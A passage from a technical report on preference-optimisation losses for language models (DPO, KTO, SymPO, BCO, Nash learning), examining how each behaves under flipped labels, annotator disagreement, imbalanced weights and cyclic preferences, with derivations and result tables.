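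Under random flips, SymPO's expected gradient, like KTO's, is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and keeps its direction. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that if the implied rewards put all answers in the same order as the true rewards, the trained policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. They assume that not all answers are equally good and that the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability.

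This second result doesn't distinguish SymPO from DPO. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any classification-calibrated loss recovers the correct order when the data cover every pair and the model is unrestricted. DPO's logistic loss is classification-calibrated, and flips below 50% leave the more likely label unchanged. With unlimited data, DPO therefore improves on the reference policy too. Any advantage SymPO has in practice must come from limited data or limited models. Nishimori and colleagues concede that their guarantee doesn't fully extend to finite samples.

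Nishimori and colleagues also conclude that unequal noise in pairs is equivalent to equal noise at the average rate. Noise is unequal when, for example, annotators wrongly choose the first answer more often than the second. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label leaves the loss on a pair unchanged. Doing this to a random half of the pairs would therefore leave the loss the same and give both kinds of error the same average rate. In one of their examples, the first answer is truly better in 80% of pairs, and annotators always judge those correctly but get half of the others wrong, so the average rate is 10%.

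The argument works for an annotator who leans towards whichever answer comes first when the order is random. It seems to need an extra condition in other cases, such as the annotator Nishimori and colleagues use as motivation, who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose that GPT-4's answer always comes first and the rates are those of the example above. Swapping positions evens out the average error rates, but the errors stay concentrated on the pairs in which the older model gave the better answer. By this report's own calculation, the expected gradient from those pairs is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, while the gradient from the other pairs keeps its full size. The trained model would therefore learn nothing about when the older model does better. Equal noise of 10% would instead multiply both gradients by 0.8. If annotators got slightly fewer than half of the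 affected pairs wrong, a fully flexible model with unlimited data would still find the right order, but a limited model might get those pairs wrong in order to fit the others.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses in two settings. In the first, they trained a small network for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs to score images of handwritten digits, where a higher digit meant a higher reward. In the second, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. The table gives accuracy on new pairs for the digits and win rates for the language model, all in percent.

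| Flipped pairs | Digits, logistic | Digits, sigmoid | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

With unlimited data, the logistic loss should keep the right order at every flip rate in the table, but on the digits its accuracy dropped by 16 points with 20% flips. Memorisation over 100 passes is a likely cause. The language models were trained for only one pass and lost much less, although the two tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The sigmoid loss also lost accuracy on the digits, particularly with 40% flips, which is consistent with symmetry protecting against flips only on average, not in a finite sample.

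For the language model, the sigmoid loss beat DPO even without added flips, by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 on UltraFeedback. At 40% flips, the highest rate, it led by 2.5 and 5.2 points, so over half of that lead existed before any flips were added. This initial lead may reflect errors already in the two datasets, or some benefit of the sigmoid loss unrelated to noise. Liang and colleagues' ROPO loss mixes DPO's logistic loss with the sigmoid loss, and it scored between the two in seven of the eight settings.

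Other results from the same experiments are less favourable to symmetry itself. The ramp loss, a straight-line version of the sigmoid, is also symmetric, but it scored 79.7 on HH-RLHF at 40% flips, level with DPO. On the clean digits, the straight-line loss that never levels off reached only 77.7%. The win rates are averages over ten rounds of generating answers, apparently from one trained model per setting, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), claims "competitive or higher performance than existing robust methods" when noise is high, which is a fair description of these results.

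### Loss shape against data format

SymPO makes it possible to separate the two ways in which KTO differs from DPO. Either kind of data can go with either loss.

| Data | Logistic loss (not symmetric) | Sigmoid loss (symmetric) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | SymPO, sigmoid version |
| Single answers | Binary Classifier Optimization | KTO with λ_D = λ_U |

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCO, which trains the policy as a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. The loss is −log σ(βr − δ) for a good answer and −log σ(δ − βr) for a bad one, where δ is a baseline that serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point.

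Jung and colleagues show that the sum of these two losses is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two answers, so minimizing the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. In their proof, the DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a+b)), and the sum of the two BCO losses is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)), where a is βr − δ for the good answer, b is δ − βr for the bad one, and a + b is the scaled margin. The product is larger because expanding it gives two additional positive terms, e^(−a) and e^(−b). Their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between the βr values of the two answers. In practice, BCO sets δ halfway between the average βr for all good answers and the average for all bad ones, using a moving average for stability.

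Real users don't rate good and bad answers to the same prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, its good ratings will come mostly from writing prompts and its bad ratings mostly from coding prompts. BCO therefore adds a second correction, in which a small classifier estimates how typical each prompt is of the well-rated set, and bad answers to more typical prompts get more weight. In a test with simulated ratings, a model trained with the basic logistic loss won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding both corrections raised this to 16.2%.

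KTO and BCO respond differently to random flips, although they use the same kind of data and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes their objectives as closely related. Applying the DPO calculation to BCO, we find that with 20% flips the optimum for a good answer is βr − δ = log 4 instead of infinity. The baseline δ is the midpoint between the average rewards of answers labelled good and bad. Flips don't change it if the data contain equal numbers of good and bad answers, because they then move the two averages towards each other by the same amount.

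KTO's ablation, which replaced 1 − σ with −log σ, compares the two losses in the bottom row of the table. The logistic loss scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BIG-Bench Hard. Nishimori and colleagues compared the two losses in the top row, and the sigmoid loss did better there too. In the left column, DPO and the logistic version of KTO had similar scores. These comparisons suggest that KTO's advantage comes from the shape of its loss rather than the data format. Consistent with this, KTO trained on only one answer per prompt, and so without pairs, still scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, several points above DPO.

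But the ablation is imperfect evidence about noise. It added no flips, so the drop could come from any difference between the two curves. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a test of programming, changed by only 0.3 points. Doubling λ_D while keeping the sigmoid loss also lowered the GSM8K score to 43.0 and the BIG-Bench Hard score to 45.3, nearly as large a drop as changing the loss produced. This fits the theory, because doubling λ_D also breaks the symmetry, but it fits equally well with the idea that any departure from the default settings hurts performance.

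The logistic version of KTO kept the reference point z0, whereas BCO uses a baseline designed for the logistic loss. Jung and colleagues found that the logistic loss on single answers beat DPO in two of four combinations of model and dataset when it used BCO's baseline, but did worse than DPO without it. The logistic version of KTO might therefore have done better with a baseline like BCO's.

In the same experiments, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on HH-RLHF. If a symmetric loss were decisive, KTO should have improved more than DPO, since HH-RLHF probably contains many disputed labels. However, the comparison put KTO at a disadvantage, because Jung and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 0.000001, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend five times that for KTO. None of these papers reports training all four losses on the same flipped labels, which would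 be the direct test.

### Unequal weights weaken the guarantee

KTO's loss is symmetric only when λ_D equals λ_U. Otherwise the losses for the two labels don't add up to a constant, and flips affect good and bad answers differently. The calculations below are this report's own and use the fact that, apart from λ, an answer has the same weight on the KTO curve under either label.

Suppose λ_D is 10, λ_U is 1 and annotators flip 5% of the labels on single answers. They label a bad answer correctly 95% of the time, which pushes it down with a strength of 1, and label it "desirable" 5% of the time, which pushes it up with a strength of 10. The expected push against a bad answer therefore falls from 1 to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, while the expected push in favour of a good answer falls only from 10 to 9.45. On average, training on the flipped labels is equivalent to training on clean labels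 with weights of 9.45 and 0.45, so the ratio between the weights rises from 10 to 21.

The push against bad answers disappears when the flip rate ε reaches λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U), which is 1/11, or about 9%, in this example. Above that threshold, KTO raises the probability of bad answers on average. With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. Unequal flip rates with equal weights have a milder effect. If annotators mislabel 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, the effective weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so KTO still pushes good answers up and bad answers down.

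Developers use weights like 10 and 1 when good answers are scarce, and scarcity itself makes flips more damaging. If a dataset has 100 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, and 5% of the labels in each group are flipped, 145 answers are marked desirable and 50 of them, about a third, are bad.

Giving the two recorded classes equal total weight in training restores a version of the guarantee. With a symmetric loss, the best model under flips is then the same as the best model on clean data with equal total weights, even if the two flip rates differ. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give this result and credit it to another 2015 paper by van Rooyen and co-authors. In the example, 955 answers are labelled "undesirable" and 145 "desirable", so λ_D should be about 6.6. The effective weights on good and bad answers are then 6.2 and 0.62, exactly the ratio of 10 needed to give the 100 good and 1,000 bad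 answers equal total weight.

In the example, λ_D is 9.9 at the upper end of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, and the flips raise the effective ratio of total weights from 1.5 to about 2. So in theory, the lower end of their range is safer when labels are noisy.

The KTO paper's experiment with scarce good answers doesn't test this danger. It used paired data with 90% of the answers marked desirable removed, and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. KTO still outperformed DPO, but removing those answers also removed 90% of the bad answers mislabeled as desirable. With 5% flips, the expected push against a bad answer would be 0.95 − 13.33 × 0.005, or about 0.88. Real user feedback is riskier if most of the answers are bad before anyone labels them, because every mistaken "desirable" label then stays in the data at the full weight of λ_D.

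## What each loss does when annotators disagree

In the earlier egg example, 60 annotators preferred the short answer, A, and 40 preferred the longer one, B. A dataset that keeps all 100 verdicts would look the same if everyone had preferred A and 40 of them had clicked on the wrong answer. Neither DPO nor KTO can treat the two cases differently, so the calculations for random flips also apply to real disagreement. However, a developer should want a different result when the disagreement is real.

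### DPO weighs the vote against the reference policy

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. In the average DPO loss, p takes the place of 1 − ε, so the optimal scaled margin is log[p / (1 − p)]. The scaled margin is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of A over B. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the odds at the optimum:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

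The vote multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by a fixed factor. With β at 0.1 and a 60–40 vote for A, the factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or 57.7. If the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write B as A, the optimal DPO policy still favours B by 1.7 to 1, even though most annotators preferred A.

This is the DPO half of Theorem 4.3, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues compare the two losses on contradictory preferences. The table shows how strongly the reference policy must favour B for B to stay ahead.

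| Share preferring A | Odds needed at β = 0.1 | Odds needed at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 60% | 57.7 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 80% | about a million to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as a worst case that combines a close vote with a poorly aligned reference policy. For a 60–40 vote at β = 0.1, it requires reference-policy odds of 57.7 to 1. That is a difference of only 4.05 nats, and the log-probabilities of whole answers often differ by much more. If each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability by one nat, five additional tokens are enough. Many pairs in which the majority prefers the longer answer probably meet this requirement.

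For the same reason, the theorem matters less than it appears to. It compares only two exact texts, but a language model rarely writes a long answer word for word, and users care whether it writes answers like A or like B.

In these cases, DPO still gives the majority's answer, A, the higher implied reward. At the optimum, it is 4.05 nats above B's, whichever answer the reference policy preferred. (The explanation below the theorem in the November 2024 version of the KTO paper reverses this inequality.) RLHF would produce the same odds, given a reward gap of log[p / (1 − p)] and the same β. The minority's answer can remain more probable because the objective penalises departures from the reference policy.

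### KTO's update and the revised theorem

To train KTO on the same votes, a developer splits each verdict into two single labels. Answer A is then desirable in a share p of its records and undesirable in the rest, and the shares for B are the other way round. Set both λ to 1, and write a for β(r(A) − z0) and b for β(r(B) − z0). The average losses on the two answers add up to

p(1 − σ(a)) + (1 − p)σ(a) + (1 − p)(1 − σ(b)) + pσ(b) = 1 − (2p − 1)[σ(a) − σ(b)].

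With z0 fixed, gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to

(2p − 1)β [σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) ∇ log π(A|x) − σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) ∇ log π(B|x)].

The first term raises the probability of A and the second lowers the probability of B. The vote appears only in the factor 2p − 1, which corresponds to 1 − 2ε for random flips. A 60–40 vote is therefore a fifth as strong as a unanimous one, and a 51–49 vote is a fiftieth as strong.

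DPO's average update has a weight of p − σ(u), which is zero at the optimum and negative beyond it. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.6, this weight starts at 0.1 and falls to zero when the gap between the two implied rewards reaches 4.05 nats. If z0 lies halfway between the two implied rewards, KTO's weight on each answer starts at 0.05 and is still 0.0495 at that gap.

In the November 2024 version, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that the optimal KTO policy "will strictly produce" the majority's answer, A, when λ_D equals λ_U. They argued that the loss falls whenever r(A) rises or r(B) falls, so the best policy must put all its probability on A. The current version claims only that the KTO update raises the likelihood of A relative to B while z0 is fixed.

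The earlier argument has a gap, because z0 depends on the policy. Suppose a policy can write only A or B, β is 0.1, and the reference policy favours B by a factor of e^30. For a policy that always writes A, z0 equals r(A), so σ(a) is 0.5 and σ(b) is 0, a difference of 0.5. For a policy that writes each answer half the time, r(A) is 15 nats above z0 and r(B) is 15 nats below it, so the difference is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64. A larger difference means a lower loss, so the mixed policy beats the one that always writes the majority's answer.

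Real training doesn't backpropagate through z0, so it would keep moving the mixed policy towards A. With only two answers and unlimited training, it would eventually approach the policy in the stronger claim. The weaker claim doesn't establish where training ends, or that A overtakes B in a run of ordinary length. A's probability can also rise relative to B's while both lose probability to other answers. In a real model, updates from other prompts also change the probabilities of A and B.

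The weaker claim doesn't separate KTO from DPO either. Starting from the reference policy, DPO's average update also raises A relative to B until DPO reaches its optimum. The losses differ in whether this increase stops at a finite margin. The theorem covers only two answers, so it doesn't address preference loops among three or more.

The derivation depends on equal weights. As with flips, unequal weights can cancel the push against B, and in this case they do so when λ_D / λ_U equals p / (1 − p). For a 60–40 vote, that ratio is 1.5, the upper end of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best in their experiments on imbalanced data from SHP, HH-RLHF and the volunteer-written OpenAssistant conversations. At that ratio, KTO raises the probability of both answers whenever the vote is closer than about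 57–43.

The result also depends on splitting pairs into opposite labels. Suppose that 100 users instead rate each answer separately. Sixty prefer A but find both answers acceptable, and the other forty accept only B. A has 60% approval and B has 100%. At the first step, KTO pushes A up with a relative strength of 0.2 and B with a relative strength of 1, so B gains on A even though most users prefer A.

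As with random flips, the shape of the loss explains more than the data format does. Although the sigmoid version of SymPO uses pairs, its margin in favor of the majority's answer grows without limit. BCO uses single answers but has a finite optimum. With its baseline δ fixed, A's reward settles log[p / (1 − p)] above δ and B's settles the same distance below it. The scaled margin therefore still depends on how the vote splits, but it is twice DPO's, or 0.81 rather than 0.41 for a 60–40 vote.

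### When the minority isn't wrong

If the 40 annotators in the minority made mistakes, a policy that follows the majority is better. DPO also moves towards the right answer, but it may stop too early to overcome a bad reference policy, whereas KTO has no such stopping point.

If the 40 annotators really want the longer answer, however, a policy that always gives the short one serves them badly. Under KTO, that policy's implied rewards also don't show how close the vote was, whereas DPO's optimal margin does.

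The vote split is easier to see in DPO's implied rewards than in its answers. If the reference policy is equally likely to write A and B, and we count only those two answers, the optimal DPO policy at β = 0.1 writes A 98% of the time after a 60–40 vote and 60% of the time after a 51–49 vote. Its outputs would match the votes only at β = 1. At the values of β developers commonly use, DPO also gives the majority far more than its share.

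In their impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how they treat the worst-off. They also warn that models trained this way could make people's preferences more alike, since the models people use influence what they prefer. But they expect cheap binary feedback to make it easier to hear from under-represented groups and to train different models for different users.

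How often these problems matter depends on how much disagreement is legitimate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref as diverging and categorizes the causes. Cho and colleagues counted 46% of that dataset's pairs as divided, so the share evidently depends on the definition. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement partly to ambiguous wording and to differences in interpretation and values, all of which can leave more than one answer valid. It warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences lose this range of valid answers if they select a single target in the end.

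A third possibility is that some annotators have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes stable preferences from weak or context-dependent ones and from answers with no preference behind them, and argues that developers should ask which of these they have collected before combining votes. This is hard to judge with a small panel, because four annotators choosing at random between two responses will all agree one time in eight.

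In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, with about three raters per answer. Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85.3% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced somewhat less toxic text than models trained on men's. Random clicking wouldn't produce this kind of difference between groups. But agreement was also low within each group, where Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44.

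They then trained DPO models on five versions of the toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the outputs. The table gives the change in toxicity from the original models, pooled over seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Rounded average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
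| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Part of the pattern may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards most of the answers, while keeping every rating preserves several for each. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both reduce an answer's ratings to one, and averaging did clearly better. But this doesn't show that the dissenters held different values. If three people make random errors on a five-point scale, their average is also a better estimate than their most common rating. The experiment also measured how toxic the models were, not whether their answers reflected minority views.

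In the same study, DPO models trained on ratings reduced to two categories lowered toxicity by 0.198, compared with 0.242 for models trained on the full scale. The binary version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data. The result is still a caution for KTO, because its binary labels require a similar reduction unless a developer weights each example by the strength of its rating.

### Training on shares of votes

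A soft preference label records the share of votes for an answer instead of naming one winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) computes it from individual judgements, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Three votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a soft label of 0.7. The study applies this to MultiPref and two HelpSteer datasets, and for a fourth dataset it uses ten reward models as the voters.

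DPO can use a soft label p̂ by averaging its losses for the two possible verdicts:

−p̂ log σ(u) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−u).

This loss is the conservative DPO loss with a separate label-flip rate for each pair instead of one fixed rate. It also equals the average loss of ordinary DPO on a dataset that keeps every vote as a separate record, so the two have the same optimum. Soft labels make a difference when the alternative is to reduce each pair's votes to a single verdict.

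If each pair's label comes from a majority vote, the training data doesn't record how the annotators split. DPO then treats a 60–40 pair like a unanimous one and has no finite optimal margin. The majority of a small panel can also differ from the majority of the population. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will favor B 35% of the time.

An experiment with images supports the view that preserving the split among annotators matters more than how the labels present it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many people. One group of models trained on the full distribution of labels for each image, and another trained on single labels supplied in proportions that matched that distribution. Over ten training runs, both had a calibration error of 0.019, so their predicted probabilities closely matched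 the observed frequencies. Majority-vote labels gave an error of 0.082. These studies include no comparable test of DPO on preference pairs, but the two average losses are equal, which gives some reason to expect a similar result.

But when each image had only a few annotators, single labels did better than soft labels in all 12 combinations of method and number of annotators, measured by how well the predictions fitted the annotators' full distribution. A share based on three votes is a poor estimate of what a population thinks, and a model trained on it as a fixed target can learn the sampling error. This matters for preference data, which usually have only a few judgements per pair.

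*VPO* (2024) handles small vote counts by estimating the preference probability with Bayesian statistics. With a uniform prior, for example, a 3–0 vote gives an estimate of 0.8 and a 300–0 vote gives 0.997, although the raw share is 1 in both cases. The method suits datasets such as SHP, which records how many votes each Reddit reply received. Users voted on each reply separately, so the ratio of votes may reflect which reply more people saw as well as which was better.

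Soft labels don't give KTO a graded optimum, because a vote share changes only the strength of its update.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) deliberately gives DPO a similar property. Its method, geometric DPO, replaces the probability of the preferred answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, using p̂ and 1 − p̂ as weights, and reverses the weights for the other answer. After cancellation, the loss is

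−log σ((2p̂ − 1)u).

Geometric DPO's gradient weight is (2p̂ − 1)σ(−(2p̂ − 1)u). At p̂ = 0.5 it is zero, so evenly split pairs have no effect. A 60–40 pair starts with a fifth of the weight of a unanimous one, the same ratio as in KTO. Because the weight never turns negative, the loss pushes towards the majority's answer without limit, only more slowly when the vote is close.

The study supports this with a synthetic example that has 100 possible actions and a linear reward. The 500,000 training examples cluster around two of the actions, one with a low reward. DPO with soft labels reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy's most likely action had a low reward. Ordinary DPO and geometric DPO shifted probability to actions with high rewards. This resembles the situation in Theorem 4.3, where representing the vote accurately isn't enough to overcome the reference policy.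 Ordinary DPO avoided the problem, apparently because it received only the winner of each pair, which made every preference look unanimous.

Whether soft-label DPO failed here depends on the developer's aim. The other two losses are better for finding the single best action, but a developer who wants to preserve a real division of opinion might prefer soft-label DPO's accurate fit. At a lower β, though, the same fit would also have moved more probability to the high-reward actions.

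The same study tested language models on summaries of Reddit posts, the conversations in HH-RLHF and a planning task. Geometric averaging consistently improved results, with the largest gains where most labels had only modest confidence. However, the labels came from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, not from people. When a model gives an answer a 70% chance of being better, that figure reflects the model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether 30% of users would prefer the other answer.

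Tests on real disagreement require datasets with individual votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for the release of such datasets and notes that HelpSteer2, which first published only average scores, now includes each annotator's judgements. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining such judgements as a problem in social choice, the theory of voting, in which majority vote is one rule among many. Most of the other rules need more information than a single choice between two answers, such as a ranking of several.

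## What each loss does with cyclic preferences

Theorem 4.3 covers only two answers, and a preference cycle needs at least three. With three answers in the data, DPO and KTO both depend on each answer's average win rate, and KTO can favour an answer over one that most annotators prefer to it.

### An even loop

The three annotators from earlier rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so their majority preferences form a loop. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall.

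DPO's best fit gives all three answers equal implied rewards, which leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference policy. At equal rewards, DPO predicts a 50% chance for every pair. The comparisons with B then push A's reward up, and the comparisons with C push it down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way. Because the average DPO loss is convex in the rewards, this balance is its minimum.

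Splitting the pairs for KTO gives each answer as many "desirable" labels as "undesirable" ones. With equal λ, an answer's losses under the two labels add up to 1, so the average loss is 0.5 whatever the policy, and the expected gradient is zero. Neither method learns anything from the loop.

One small difference is that if updates from other prompts raise A, DPO's average gradient pulls A back towards the other two answers, while KTO's loss is flat and leaves A where it is. With unequal weights of λ_D at 1.5 and λ_U at 1, KTO pushes all three answers up, taking probability from every other answer to the prompt.

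### An uneven loop

Suppose A beats B in 60% of verdicts, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%, and the dataset contains each pair equally often. An answer's average win probability is its chance of beating a random answer from those it is compared with. For B, this is the average of 40% and 90%, which is 65%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Scaled implied reward at DPO's optimum | 0 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
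| Net push from KTO at the first step | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

The values in the last row are relative to the push on an answer that wins every comparison. KTO pushes B up and C down and applies no push to A, although A can still lose probability as B gains it. DPO also puts B first, even though A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. If the reference policy writes only these answers, each with equal probability, the optimal DPO policy at β = 0.1 writes B about 98% of the time.

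The fitted rewards get two of the three pairs backwards. They predict that B beats A 60% of the time and that A beats C 60% of the time, but the true figure for both is 40%. For B against C, they predict 70% instead of 90%. All three errors are about 20 percentage points and run in the same direction round the loop. The fit reproduces each answer's average win rate but discards the cyclic part of the data.

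If the dataset keeps only the majority verdict for each pair, it also loses the information about averages. A, B and C then win one comparison each, and both methods treat the loop as evenly balanced.

These percentages can't come from a single group in which everyone judges every pair and has a consistent ranking. A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority verdicts, so the percentages can total at most 200, but here they total 210. At least a tenth of the group would have to have cyclic preferences themselves. The numbers could also arise if different people judged different pairs. Lowering the 90% to 80% makes the percentages possible with consistent rankings. If 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B, both losses still favour B.

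### The Borda count

The reason both losses favour B is quite general. Let s_i be the scaled implied reward of answer i, p_ij the share of verdicts in which i beats j, and n_ij the number of times the dataset compares them. At the minimum of the average DPO loss, every answer i satisfies

Σ_j n_ij [p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)] = 0.

When the dataset has the same number of comparisons for every pair, the n_ij cancel, and each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average win probability in the data. Since the predicted average rises with s_i, ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win probability.

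Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for reward models that use the Bradley-Terry model. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any reward to any answer. They call the average win probability the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also proves the result. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model, so the result also applies to its implied rewards, though not necessarily to the answers' probabilities.

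KTO reaches the average more directly. An answer is labelled "desirable" whenever it wins a comparison, so its share of desirable labels is its average win probability, w. With equal λ, the expected push on the answer is proportional to 2w − 1. KTO therefore raises all answers that win more than half their comparisons and lowers all those that win less than half, with no finite stopping point in either direction. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds that a pairwise analogue of KTO similarly reduces, in one limit, to the expected win rate against the reference policy. That analogue works on preference probabilities and isn't the original KTO loss.

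Ranking by average win probability can conflict with majority rule even when there is no loop. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the links between machine learning and voting theory, points out that the Borda count, which ranks options this way, can fail to select an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose 55 people rank three answers A > B > C, 5 rank them A > C > B, and 40 rank them B > C > A. A beats both rivals by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 95 to 5, so B's average win probability is 0.675, compared with 0.60 for A. DPO gives B the highest implied reward, and KTO pushes B up harder than it pushes A.

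This limits what Theorem 4.3 guarantees. With only A and B in the data, KTO raises the majority's answer relative to the minority's. Adding comparisons with C reverses that, even though no annotator's preference between A and B has changed.

Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the developer wants. In this example, 40 people put A last and only 5 put B last, so B is a reasonable compromise. In the uneven loop, every answer loses to some other answer, and B's only defeat, by 60 to 40, is no worse than A's.

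A more practical problem is that annotators can help their favourite under the Borda count by misreporting their other preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 55 people who rank the answers A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 0.675 to 0.40 and A would come first.

### When some pairs are more common

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies leaderboards built from pairwise votes, warns that the Borda result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Preference datasets are rarely balanced, because the models that generate the answers write some kinds much more often than others.

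*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that when both answers in each pair come from the same policy, the Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's chance of beating a random answer from that policy. If the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the rewards depend on which policy generated the answers.

The effect can be large. If the percentages of the uneven loop stay the same but the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, most of the comparisons for B and C are against A, which beats B and loses to C. Against a random answer from this policy, C wins 54% of the time and B wins 46%. DPO's fitted rewards become about +0.16 for C and −0.16 for B, and KTO likewise pushes C up and B down. Both methods therefore favour C over B, even though B wins 90% of the verdicts between them.

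The two methods can also disagree when the dataset compares some pairs more often than others. Suppose it never compares C with A. DPO can fit the remaining two pairs exactly, with A 0.41 above B and B 2.20 above C, so it ranks A first. In the KTO data, A is marked desirable in 60% of its records and B in 65%. B also appears in twice as many records, so its total push is three times as strong as A's. This puts B above A, and with z0 fixed, nothing in the KTO loss later reverses that order.

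DPO also pushes B hardest at its first step, but that push fades as the margin between B and C approaches its optimum, and the comparison with A then decides the order. In effect, DPO adjusts for the strength of an answer's opponents, while KTO gives B full credit for beating a weak one. Unlike most of the differences between the losses so far, this one comes from the data format. It favours DPO when the preferences are transitive, but in a loop the same adjustment can mislead. Here, the fitted rewards imply that A would beat C 93% of the time, when it actually wins 40%.

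### Nash learning from human feedback

A method meant to handle loops can't assume that each answer has one reward. Munos and colleagues instead use a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. It can represent a loop because it scores pairs. In the ideal case, its estimates also don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

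The method then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

This defines a game in which two players each submit a policy, and a player's payoff is the chance that people prefer that player's answer over the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy, and no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

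For the uneven loop, the equilibrium policy writes A two thirds of the time and B and C one sixth each. An answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's large margin over C raises A's share. Against this mixture, each of the three answers wins exactly half the time. A policy that always writes B, the answer DPO and KTO favour, loses 60% of the time to one that always writes A.

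Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, it forms an opponent by taking a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the reference policy. To get the next policy, it multiplies the opponent's probability for each answer y by exp(η · P(y beats the opponent)), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Unlike DPO and KTO, this method uses an opponent that changes as the policy changes. Suppose all three answers start out equally likely. B has the best record against that mixture, so the first round raises B's probability, as the other two losses do. But once the policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A wins 57% of the time against the policy's own answers and B only 53%, so A's probability starts to rise. DPO and KTO train on a fixed set of comparisons, in which B's record never gets worse.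 A fixed opponent has the same limitation, and Munos and colleagues point out that IPO, another pairwise loss, uses one.

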